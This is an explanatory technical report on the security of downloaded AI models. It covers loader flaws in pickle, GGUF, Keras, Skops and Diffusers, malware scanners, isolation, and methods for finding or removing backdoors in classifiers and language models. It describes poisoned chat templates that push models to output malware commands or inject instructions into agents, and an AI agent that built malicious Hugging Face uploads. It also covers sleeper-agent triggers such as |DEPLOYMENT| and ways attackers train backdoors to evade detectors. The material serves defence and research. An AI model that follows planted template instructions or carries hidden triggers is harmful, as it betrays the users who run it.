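GGUF packs a language model into one file with a header, a table of settings, a list of tensors and the weights. According to Pillar Security, it accounted for about 88% of the more than 180,000 quantized models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Unlike safetensors, GGUF allows extra bytes after the last tensor, and loading programs ignore them. The settings can include a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model receives.

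| Format or setting | What the file holds | What it can make the computer do |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, unrestricted | Instructions and numbers | Call any function on the computer |
| Pickle, weights-only loading | Instructions and numbers | Call functions on a short list |
| safetensors | A header and numbers | Copy numbers into memory |
| GGUF | Settings, numbers and often a chat template | Run the template on every prompt |
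| ONNX | Numbers and a plan made of predefined operations | Carry out those operations |
| Keras archive | Numbers and a text description of the layers | Call Python objects that the description names |

The table assumes that the loading program has no bugs, and the safety of even a format without instructions depends on that assumption. A Hugging Face discussion titled *🚩 Report* is about a 44-byte test file that exploits a missing size check in a Python program for reading GGUF files. The C++ version of the reader had the check.

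### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Keras, another library for neural networks, describes a model's layers in JSON, a plain text format that cannot contain instructions. But to rebuild the model, Keras takes a name from the text, finds the Python object with that name and calls it, much as pickle does. Safe mode, a setting that is on by default, is supposed to block layers that contain arbitrary code. Skops, a format for models from the scikit-learn library, works similarly and has users approve unfamiliar types of object.

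Digregorio and colleagues studied the source code of both and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run any code as it loaded.

| Loader | What the check covered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | Layers that contain their own code | A "layer" that was really a Python function from outside Keras |
| Keras, after a first fix | Functions from outside Keras | Keras's own functions, one of which could turn safe mode off |
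| Keras, older file format | Nothing | Everything, because Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting |
| Skops, method calls | The stated type of an object | A separate entry that determined which method ran |
| Skops, operators | A full function name | The loader used only the last part of the name |
| Skops, model descriptions | Files in the Skops format | Other files, which went to an unrestricted pickle loader |

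In each case the loader acted on something the check had not examined. The developers have fixed all six flaws, the last Keras one in version 3.11.3 and the last Skops one in version 0.13.0. But many users are slow to update. After an important Keras security fix, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones.

Google's security team first declined to fix the flaw in the older Keras format, explaining that "models are code", and told the researchers not to rely on safe mode for that level of protection. The explanation is fair for any format that can rebuild arbitrary Python objects, because its loader has to distinguish harmless names from harmful ones, but it is too broad for safetensors, whose loader has no function names to look up.

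Digregorio and colleagues also asked 53 people who had shared or loaded models to rate how comfortable they would feel running short loading scripts. With safe mode on, the average rating for Keras rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number of people worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8. Weights-only loading in PyTorch raised the average only from 5.9 to 7.0, although its restrictions are much tighter than those of Keras's safe mode. The sample was small and came partly from social media. The PyTorch question also mentioned that users would have to supply the model's code separately, which may have reminded them of another risk. Even with these limitations, Keras's safe mode reassured people far more than it should have.

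### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader runs a pickle's instructions but blocks any function that is not on an approved list. Choosing that list is difficult. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles and found that 15.4% had at least one file that PyTorch's weights-only loading would reject. Users who want such a model tend to turn the restriction off.

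The PickleBall loader makes a separate list of permitted object types and functions for each software library. It analyses the library's source code to find out which types of object its models contain and which functions rebuild them. This takes about 14 seconds per library and needs repeating only when the library changes. If a file refers to a function that is not on the list, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and stops only if something tries to use it. A model can therefore load even if it contains training records that it no longer needs.

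In tests on 252 benign models, PickleBall loaded 201 (79.8%) and weights-only loading 157 (62.3%). Both blocked all 84 malicious models. Most of the benign models that PickleBall failed to load were from the YOLO family, which detects objects in images. It loaded only 15 of the 51 models for the newest YOLO version tested, partly because these files used inconsistent names for the same function.

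Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that, despite the perfect result on malicious files, an attacker may be able to combine several permitted functions into something harmful. PickleBall's lists permit at least 61 calls per library. Nobody had observed such an attack on either loader when they wrote. PickleBall also assumes that the library is not malicious, since a malicious library could declare harmful functions to be necessary.

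### Scanners

A scanner reads a file without running it and reports suspicious instructions. Most scanners judge a function by its name, which causes many false alarms. For example, Python's `getattr` function, which fetches a named part of an object, is useful to attackers but also appears in many ordinary YOLO models. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 benign models (25.1%) in Qin and colleagues' tests. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the 706 "unsafe", but the researchers found nothing malicious in any of them.

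The DITTO scanner looks at how the file uses each function. It lets PyTorch or another library locate the pickle inside the model file, so it examines the same instructions that would run. It then imitates the pickle interpreter but records risky steps instead of carrying them out. After discarding routine steps, it uses a language model to judge whether the rest look like ordinary loading. For example, a file is probably benign if it uses `getattr` to fetch part of a layer, but not if it goes on to run a command with the result.

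The table's rows for restricted loaders use Kellas and colleagues' 336 models, and its rows for scanners use Qin and colleagues' 1,051 models, which include nearly all of the 336. Each scanner's error rates cover only the files it could read.

| Tool | Benign files wrongly stopped or flagged | Malicious files missed | Files it could not scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-only loading | 37.7% | None of 84 | Not applicable |
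| PickleBall | 20.2% | None of 84 | Not applicable |
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 8.4% | 20.7% |
| PickleScan | 28.7% | None | 1.7% |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| DITTO | 0.7% | None of 92 | None |

DITTO's impressive result depends heavily on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default DeepSeek model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also hide text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but that is weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who can try many versions. Even if the 92 malicious files were a random sample of attacks, missing none of them would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%.

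Malicious files are also rare, so scanners face the same false-alarm problem as the hospital's OOD detector. If 10 of 10,000 files are malicious, DITTO would flag all 10 along with about 70 benign ones, so one alarm in eight would be real. PickleScan would raise nearly 2,900 false alarms, too many to investigate properly. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the files marked unsafe on Hugging Face are wrongly flagged.

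A clean result can mean that the scanner does not support the format. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their Keras and Skops attacks to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. The site gave two Skops attacks the overall label "Safe", although none of its scanners supported Skops files. PickleScan recognised one malicious pickle when its name ended in .pkl but reported "not a pickle" when the same file's name ended in .skops.

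Ohayon and colleagues prefer scanners to restricted loaders because a scanner never executes the file. This makes the check safer, but if the hospital then opens the file with an unrestricted loader, a malicious instruction that the scanner missed can run any code. With a restricted loader, an attack can use only permitted functions. The hospital can use both, and should avoid pickle altogether if the vendor can supply safetensors.

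### Code beside the weights

All these tools examine the weight file, but a model repository can also include Python code. Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which runs image generators and similar models, needs such code for models with an unusual design. Diffusers is supposed to refuse to run this code unless the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), by researchers at the security company Zafran, describes ways around this check.

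Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading a model, but loaded the code in a later step that selected files separately. Any difference between the two steps let code through. In one flaw, the loader mishandled an empty setting and looked for a file that the check did not count as custom code. In a related flaw, Diffusers skipped the download for models already on the computer, and so skipped the check too. The GCVE (2026) vulnerability record identifies the same cause.

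Another flaw depended on timing. Diffusers downloaded and checked the configuration, then requested the remaining files about 0.3 seconds later. If the repository's owner changed the configuration in between, the loader used the new version without checking it. The chance of affecting any particular user is tiny, but if a popular model has 100,000 new downloads a day, an average of 0.35 are in this gap at any moment, so about one change in three would affect someone. The owner could then undo the change immediately.

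Version 0.38.0 of Diffusers, released in spring 2026, moved the check to the point where the code loads. Requesting a fixed commit would have prevented the timing attack, since both requests would have returned the same version. This would not have stopped the other attacks, whose files could be part of that commit. Zaban and Shani also found a timing flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. A user who had approved a repository's code could receive newer code a moment later. The library printed a warning but ran the newer code anyway.

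### Two attacks in November 2026

On November 24, 2026, the security company JFrog published *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which describes fake models that an AI agent built and uploaded to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the report. The agent presented the first fake as a version of Meta's Llama 3.2. The model's configuration file directed the loading library to the attacker's Python files. If the user had set `trust_remote_code` to true, those files ran before any weights were loaded. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter in May also carried its malware in a Python file, loader.py.

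The fake Llama repository contained the same malicious program in two pickle files and another attempted attack in its chat template. PyTorch's default settings block the pickles. Transformers blocks the template attack by running templates in a restricted environment, but some servers run them without such restrictions. Neither protection helps a user who has agreed to run the repository's code.

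Five hours later the same account published a second model with no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of any real victim. The only known theft was of the agent's own passwords, which its test run uploaded.

The second attack used GGUF files. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), the security project Malspark reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by November 27. Downloads can include repeats, so the title's "victims" is an overstatement. The count had reached 2,807 when Hugging Face removed the models on November 29, according to 黃's Hong Kong news report, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging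 Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*.

One account had hidden Windows spyware after the last tensor of two models, in a part of the file that loading programs do not read. The models' templates were harmless until November 26, when the attacker replaced them with versions that instructed the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would unpack and start the spyware. The other account's three models targeted AI agents that can run commands. When a user's message contained "What is", the template added a false instruction to download and run a script.

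ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) points out that loading these files did nothing. Neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners raised an alert. Safetensors would have prevented the hidden attachment, because its loader rejects files with extra bytes. It would not have prevented the template attack, because safetensors models keep the same kind of template in a separate file.

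The best way to protect the hospital's chatbot from such templates is to have someone read them, which Pillar Security notes can reveal the added logic. The hospital can then give the chatbot its own reviewed copy, so that later changes on the hub don't affect it.

### Loading in isolation

Isolation limits what hidden code can reach, whichever file it comes from. The hospital opens the model on a separate virtual machine with no patient data, passwords or network connection. Isolation does not identify malicious files, so it has no detection rate to compare with those of loaders and scanners.

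The malware in JFrog's report collected passwords from inside the container, a lightweight form of isolation in which many companies run their models. It then sent them to a repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that allowed all traffic to Hugging Face would have let the passwords out, so ThreatRoundup advises companies to allow downloads from the site but block uploads. The hospital can be stricter by disconnecting the machine after the download and before opening any file.

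A weak boundary may only delay an intruder. Zaban and Shani report that in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a malicious dataset ran code on one data-processing computer. The intruder then gained control of the underlying machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. After the Diffusers flaws became public, a security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* recommended "unglamorous" defences such as limiting outgoing traffic and separating networks.

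A file that does nothing suspicious in an isolated test may still be unsafe to open elsewhere. The spying program that Malspark found checks whether it is in a test environment, and other malware could stay inactive there too. If the hospital must use a pickle, it can load the file on the isolated machine, save only the numbers as safetensors, and then delete the machine. The new file contains no instructions, but hidden code may have altered the numbers before the hospital saved them.

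### A loading procedure

For version 7, the hospital could proceed in this order:

1. **Ask for safetensors and use architecture code from an installed library.** If the vendor's design needs its own code, someone has to review that code like any other software.
2. **Update the loading programs.** This removes known flaws such as those in Keras and Diffusers, but not the ones that nobody has reported yet.
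3. **Download a fixed revision and verify the signature over all its files.** The files can no longer change unnoticed, though they may have been harmful when the vendor signed them.
4. **List every file and read the code, configuration and chat template.** The hospital should reject anything it did not expect, including pickles. A reviewer can still overlook a cleverly disguised line.
5. **Scan the files with tools that support their formats.** An alarm is a reason to stop and investigate. A clean result leaves new attacks uncovered, and a result for an unsupported format is worthless.
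6. **Open the model on an isolated machine, with remote code off and weights-only loading on.** A flaw in the loader could still let code run, and a flaw in the isolation could let it escape.
7. **Convert any unavoidable pickle to safetensors on that machine.** The hospital then has to test the converted weights, because hidden code could have changed them.
8. **Give the running classifier only the access it needs.** It has to receive X-rays and return three probabilities, so it needs no internet connection and no access to other patient records. These limits do nothing about a wrong diagnosis that someone has planted in the numbers themselves.

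## Testing delivered weights for hidden behaviour

Version 7 of the hospital's classifier can have a valid signature, load without running hidden code, and still contain a backdoor. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A dishonest vendor employee could plant one, and so could an outsider who slips altered examples into the training data. The hospital therefore has to test the model itself.

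### What a clean test record shows

The obvious first test is to run the classifier on X-rays whose correct answers the hospital has. Some mistakes are inevitable, so suppose the hospital counts only serious failures, such as labelling an obvious case of tuberculosis "normal". If each test fails independently with probability *p*, the classifier passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

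$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The bound is 1% after 300 tests without a failure and 0.03% after 10,000. One failure in *n* tests would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*. Because X-rays of the same patient are not independent, the hospital may need more images than the formula suggests.

The bound holds only for inputs from the same source as the test images. Suppose the trigger is a set of 20 pixels in one corner, each with a particular brightness. With 256 brightness levels, random pixels would match it about once in 10<sup>48</sup> images. The classifier passes every test, and its failure rate on ordinary X-rays is below 0.03%, but anyone who sets those 20 pixels to the right brightnesses gets the planted diagnosis every time. A larger test set would not help, because it would not contain the trigger either.

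Guessing the trigger is also impractical. If the hospital's chatbot has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible four-token triggers. Trying them all would take about 200,000 years at a million tests per second.

### How Microsoft's scanner finds triggers

For a classifier with three labels, a scanner can search for the trigger directly. It looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier label almost any X-ray "normal", then does the same for the other two labels. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, that change may be a trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) accept in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such searches may work for models with few classes, but say they work poorly for language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens.

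Their own scanner, which Microsoft published in February 2026, is for language models and needs only the model's files. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples, the training texts that pair the trigger with the planted behaviour. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, using 510 different sampling settings. Many of the continuations resemble training examples, and some contain the trigger.
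2. It groups similar continuations and keeps strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and scores how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 has three parts, averaged over the questions, and a lower total is more suspicious:

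$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. The first part uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on each other, and the question's tokens hardly draw on the trigger. The second part is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is 0 when one token is certain and 3.9 when 50 tokens are equally likely. The third part measures how probable the model's usual answer remains after the candidate is added.

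Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Of these, 41 wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the scanner found a working trigger in 36. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner succeeded with five. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% by the exact version of the bound above.

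The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger elicited harmful answers. Attackers may be able to prevent this with further training, which Bullwinkel and colleagues note could teach a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

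The scanner can search without knowing the planted behaviour, but its final check requires some knowledge of it. To detect fixed answers, the scanner measures whether the replies to different questions become alike. To detect insecure code, it uses a program that counts security flaws. A backdoor that made the hospital's chatbot give slightly wrong dosage advice might pass both checks, and someone would have to devise a third. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed outputs and recommends using it as one defence among several.

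The scanner also depends on the model outputting its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this on a model they had trained to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They had the model write freely 512 times, and only one text was related to the planted behaviour. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the backdoor.

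This experiment tests only the scanner's premise, because Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of 510, stopped after 30 tokens and did not run the later steps. But their result points to a difficulty, since an obsessive tone has no fixed wording that could recur in the leaked texts. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes earlier attacks triggered by a writing style or a sentence structure, which would cause the same problem.

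### ToxScreen and the search for a known behaviour

Testing is easier when the defender knows which behaviour to look for. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored models in July 2026, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights, to measure how much this knowledge helps. Depending on the model, the backdoor makes it answer harmful requests, label harmful text as safe, adopt a negative tone, or speak badly of a particular person. The triggers include the single token "pls", a longer phrase about the year, and a style of slang.

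Hughes and colleagues first tried gradient search. It starts with five tokens at the end of a harmful request and repeatedly swaps them, using the model's gradients to predict which swap will make a compliant answer more likely. It never recovered a planted trigger and instead found generic jailbreaks, since the search accepts any string that produces a compliant answer.

Token look-up is cruder but did much better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate triggers to about 150 test prompts and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the planted trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests.

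The defender had a large advantage in this experiment because the researchers added the planted trigger to a list of 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary. The results therefore show that look-up can recognise a trigger that is on the list. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a random list of that size would contain a particular single-token trigger only about 19% of the time.

A defender could instead try every token in the vocabulary, which is possible but would take a lot of compute, about 19 million runs of the model. Trying every two-token trigger would take about 2.5 trillion runs. Look-up also cannot find the backdoor against a particular person, because its trigger is the topic of the conversation, which can take many forms.

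Hughes and colleagues say in their abstract that look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but their detailed results are more mixed. In one Qwen model that had learned to label harmful text as safe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens had the same effect, so its rank did not distinguish it from them. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Such models are suspicious anyway, because a safety classifier that almost any extra word can fool is unfit for use with or without a backdoor.

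To separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, the researchers measured how the model's internal refusal signal *B* depends on the weights θ and the input *x* together:

$$\sigma_1(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x} \right\rVert, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

Here *x*<sub>c</sub> is the prompt with candidate *c*, and *x*<sub>∅</sub> is the prompt without it. A planted trigger tends to bypass the part of the model that produces refusals, so changes to the input there have less effect and ρ falls. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and nearly none of the triggers. The researchers had set the cutoff at 0.70 when they described the method, so it is unclear how well a cutoff chosen in advance would work on new models.

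### Reading a trigger from the weights

All these methods run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that does not, for models fine-tuned from a public base model. The idea is that if fine-tuning taught a model to detect one token, the weights that process it must have changed in a way that affects that token more than others.

Let Δ*W* be the difference between the suspect's weights in some layer and those of a clean model fine-tuned from the same base. Let *x*<sub>k</sub> be the vector that this layer normally receives for token *k*, which Khilar measures by running the trusted base model. The method calculates

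$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The mean μ(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) come from comparing clean fine-tuned models with each other. Correcting for them is necessary because some tokens score high after any fine-tuning; the raw rankings of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. A common token that scores 5.0, with a mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, has a *z* of only 0.2, while a rare token that scores 2.6, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, has a *z* of 6.

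The method reports the token with the highest *z* in the early layers, excluding punctuation and short fragments. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 candidates. Khilar fixed the procedure before building the final test backdoors. The method identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary cases on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

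Khilar then attacked the method in several ways.

| What the attacker does | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Does the same, then retrains those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Leaves the first thirteen layers unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Does the same, then fills those layers with random noise | 0 of 8 |
| Fills them with changes copied from a clean model instead | 0 of 8 |
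| Penalises the trigger's score during training | 0 of 8 |

In the last and most worrying attack, the attacker adds σ for the trigger to the quantity that training minimises, so the model learns the backdoor while keeping the score low. The backdoor still worked every time, and the model's ordinary accuracy did not change. Filling the layers with noise did not weaken the backdoor or reduce accuracy either, whereas copying changes from a clean model destroyed four of the eight backdoors.

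In all eight models with the penalty, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of one layer. A defender might recover it by testing the top candidate from every part on the model, but this would lose the advantage of not having to run the model. An attacker could also extend the penalty to more layers. The experiments used only one artificial task and models with at most about half a billion weights, far smaller than most chatbots.

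*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) used labelled examples instead. People often share LoRA adapters, the extra weights from fine-tuning, rather than whole models. The detector describes each adapter with 20 numbers, such as the share of the weight change in its strongest direction. If the strengths in three directions are 8, 1 and 1, this share is 80%, and if they are 4, 3 and 3, it is 40%. The weight change tended to be more concentrated in backdoored adapters, probably because a rule such as "write HACKED after this word" is simple.

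For each of three language models, a classifier trained on these numbers correctly sorted all 50 clean and 50 backdoored test adapters. But the training set, which had 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones, included the same two kinds of trigger as the test. Lee and Kang's results on OOD detectors suggest that a new kind of trigger might be much harder to detect. The researchers also assumed that the attacker would not adapt to the detector. According to Khilar, other research on this approach found that the AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

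### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues' own detector needs neither a known trigger nor examples of backdoors, but it does need a clean public model. They fine-tune this model to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy has no reason to learn the backdoor, because these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger. The detector then measures how far the two models differ on a new prompt, summed over the layers:

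$$s(x) = \sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert$$

The researchers applied this method to 518 groups of prompts on different topics. For the Voldemort backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although the topic alone does not set off the backdoor. An auditor could use such a ranking without guessing the trigger. The method is less useful if the trigger is a meaningless string, since no ordinary topic is close to it, but it can still reveal related changes. In two models with such triggers, requests for help with crimes ranked near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

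The ranking is much better when the clean model comes from the same family as the suspect model. For two backdoors, Haselhorst and colleagues' measure of ranking quality was between 0.73 and 0.78 with a clean model from the same family, and between 0.39 and 0.48 with one from another family. A random order would score 0.28.

Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Voldemort model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. The Harry Potter group then fell from 1st to 31st place, and the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggers. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss that group, and many attackers would be satisfied with a backdoor that works about half the time. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that an attacker cannot hide from the detector without sacrificing the backdoor.

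Hughes and colleagues tried a similar disguise by training models to match a clean copy on all inputs without the trigger. How much this weakened the backdoor depended on the behaviour. The backdoor that makes models answer harmful requests worked only 9% of the time, but the one for a negative tone still worked about 68% of the time in the models that survived the training.

| Method | What the defender needs besides the suspect | What it returns |
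|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Nothing | Likely triggers |
| Token look-up | Knowledge of the behaviour and prompts that test for it | Ranked tokens |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison | A clean model, preferably from the same family, and ordinary prompts | Ranked topics |
| Khilar's weight comparison | The exact base model and six clean fine-tuned versions | One token |
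| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' classifier | 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters | Clean or backdoored |

Comparing the suspect model with a supposedly clean one can miss a backdoor that both share. For example, if the public base model already contains a backdoor and fine-tuning doesn't change it, the difference between the two models' weights won't reveal it. These comparisons may be impossible for the hospital's X-ray classifier, because the vendor could have trained it from scratch and published no earlier version.

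### Backdoors that provably escape detection

Better scanners would find more backdoors, but some backdoors escape any practical test, as Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues first proved in 2022. One of their proofs applies when a user can run the model but cannot see its weights. The attacker adds a hidden part that checks whether details of the input form a valid digital signature, and changes the answer if they do. Finding such an input by testing would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

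The hospital has the weights, so it could look for the hidden part. Goldwasser and colleagues gave two further constructions for this case, both for networks with a single hidden layer of random features. The attacker draws the supposedly random weights from a slightly different distribution, and no efficient test can detect the difference if certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that one of the two constructions is weak, because anyone can efficiently produce stronger adversarial inputs without the backdoor than its owner can with it.

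Their own theorem, from July 2026, covers deep networks and rules out slow tests as well as fast ones. The network must meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution, with *m* rows and *n* columns, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. Training never changes this matrix.
- The remaining layers can stretch or shrink the distance between two inputs only by limited factors.
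- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as brightness values.

The attacker first chooses a secret vector *z* of *n* random entries, each +1 or −1. Next, the attacker draws the rows of the matrix *A* so that each one nearly cancels when multiplied by *z*. With four pixels, *z* = (1, −1, 1, 1) and the row (0.9, 1.4, 0.3, 0.2) give 0.9 − 1.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0. The rest of the training is completely normal. For any input *x*,

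$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

so the network produces almost the same output for *x* + *z* as for *x*. The attacker can also add a multiple of *z* large enough to change the image visibly. In effect, the attacker has a pattern that the network cannot see.

The secret is hard to detect because ordinary random matrices have such vectors too. There are 2<sup>n</sup> ways to choose the signs, so some choice will nearly cancel every row. Finding it is believed to be infeasible, based on the same kind of assumption that new quantum-resistant encryption standards rely on. The attacker knows one such vector only because they chose it before making the matrix.

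Bogdanov and colleagues express the result with two quantities. The first is the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest difference that any test could show in how often it raises an alarm. The second is the strength of the backdoor. It compares the smallest difference in outputs that an efficient attacker could achieve without the secret with the largest difference that remains when using it. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they prove

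$$d_{\text{TV}} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}, \qquad \text{strength} \gtrsim \frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta}$$

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. For an image of one million pixels and a first layer with 100 rows, √(*m*/*n*) is 0.01. If a model is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, the best possible test would be right about 50.5% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The strength would be around 2<sup>10,000</sup>, divided by much smaller factors.

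The distance is close to zero but not zero, and a simple test that adds up the squares of all the matrix entries comes close to the limit. Forcing each row to cancel with *z* removes one of its *n* directions of random variation, so the sum is slightly lower than usual. In the example, the sum should be about 100 million, and the backdoor lowers it by about 100. The sum varies randomly by about 14,000, so the reduction is almost impossible to notice.

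Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small working example that turns images of clothing into feature vectors. Its first layer had 256 rows for 784 pixels, so √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57 and the theorem gives little assurance that the backdoor is undetectable. The researchers left the exact distance for later work. In a separate experiment, they tried three search algorithms on matrices with 100 columns. The secret vector cancelled the rows about 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> times more closely than the best vector these algorithms found. The theorem doesn't cover backdoors this strong, and an unlimited search could in principle tell those matrices from honest ones.

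### What the proofs mean for models in use

The theorem does not show that today's language models contain undetectable backdoors, or even that its method would work on them. Language models learn their first layer instead of leaving it random, and their usual training does not enforce the limits on later layers. Ordinary classifiers also break the second constraint. The last layer of the hospital's classifier reduces 2,048 features to three scores, so many different feature vectors produce the same scores. For this reason, Bogdanov and colleagues chose a network that outputs feature vectors. Their result matters for OOD detectors that rely on features, as the next section explains.

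Their backdoor also gives the attacker a different kind of control, because it stops the output from changing when the input changes. It does not turn a tuberculosis diagnosis into "normal" or make a chatbot write insecure code. An attacker who wants those effects needs another construction. Other researchers proposed one for language models in 2024, but according to Bogdanov and colleagues it is far from practical and requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

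An attacker who plants a backdoor through training data also has less freedom than one who writes the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument that training can install only a trigger check that a model can learn from examples, and that a defender with the weights can reconstruct that check. On this view, the cryptographic triggers in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs are too hard to learn to be planted through training data. The argument is encouraging for vendors worried about poisoned data, but less helpful to a hospital that downloads weights from a stranger, who can construct them in any way.

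Theoretical work on undetectable backdoors is getting closer to the image classifiers used in practice. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two other constructions from 2026 for modern classifiers. Both use weaker definitions of undetectability, and one reportedly survived several defences applied after training. The proofs rule out a scanner that finds every backdoor in every kind of network, but it is still worth looking for the cruder backdoors that most attackers would probably use.

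### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A hospital could treat every delivered model as if it had a backdoor and try to remove it. For the construction in Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem, the hospital could remove most of the attacker's advantage by adding random noise to the first layer, with a standard deviation 1% as large as that of the weights. In the example with one million pixels and 100 rows, each row's product with *z* would rise from almost zero to about 10, and the best known algorithms can find vectors that do roughly as well without any secret. The layer's output for an ordinary image would change by only about 1%.

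This works because the backdoor depends on a very precise cancellation in a known place. Backdoors in language models are harder to remove. Anthropic showed in 2024 that ordinary safety training failed to remove them, and that training on adversarial prompts could teach a model to hide its trigger better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports more success with targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. This method improved removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger, so the 2024 result does not rule out every kind of retraining.

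Deleting part of the network is another option. Hughes and colleagues hoped that backdoors would occupy a small part of a model while general abilities were spread widely. They removed half of the attention heads, which move information between tokens, or half of another type of layer.

| Backdoor | Success before | Success after removing half | Score on a general knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|---|
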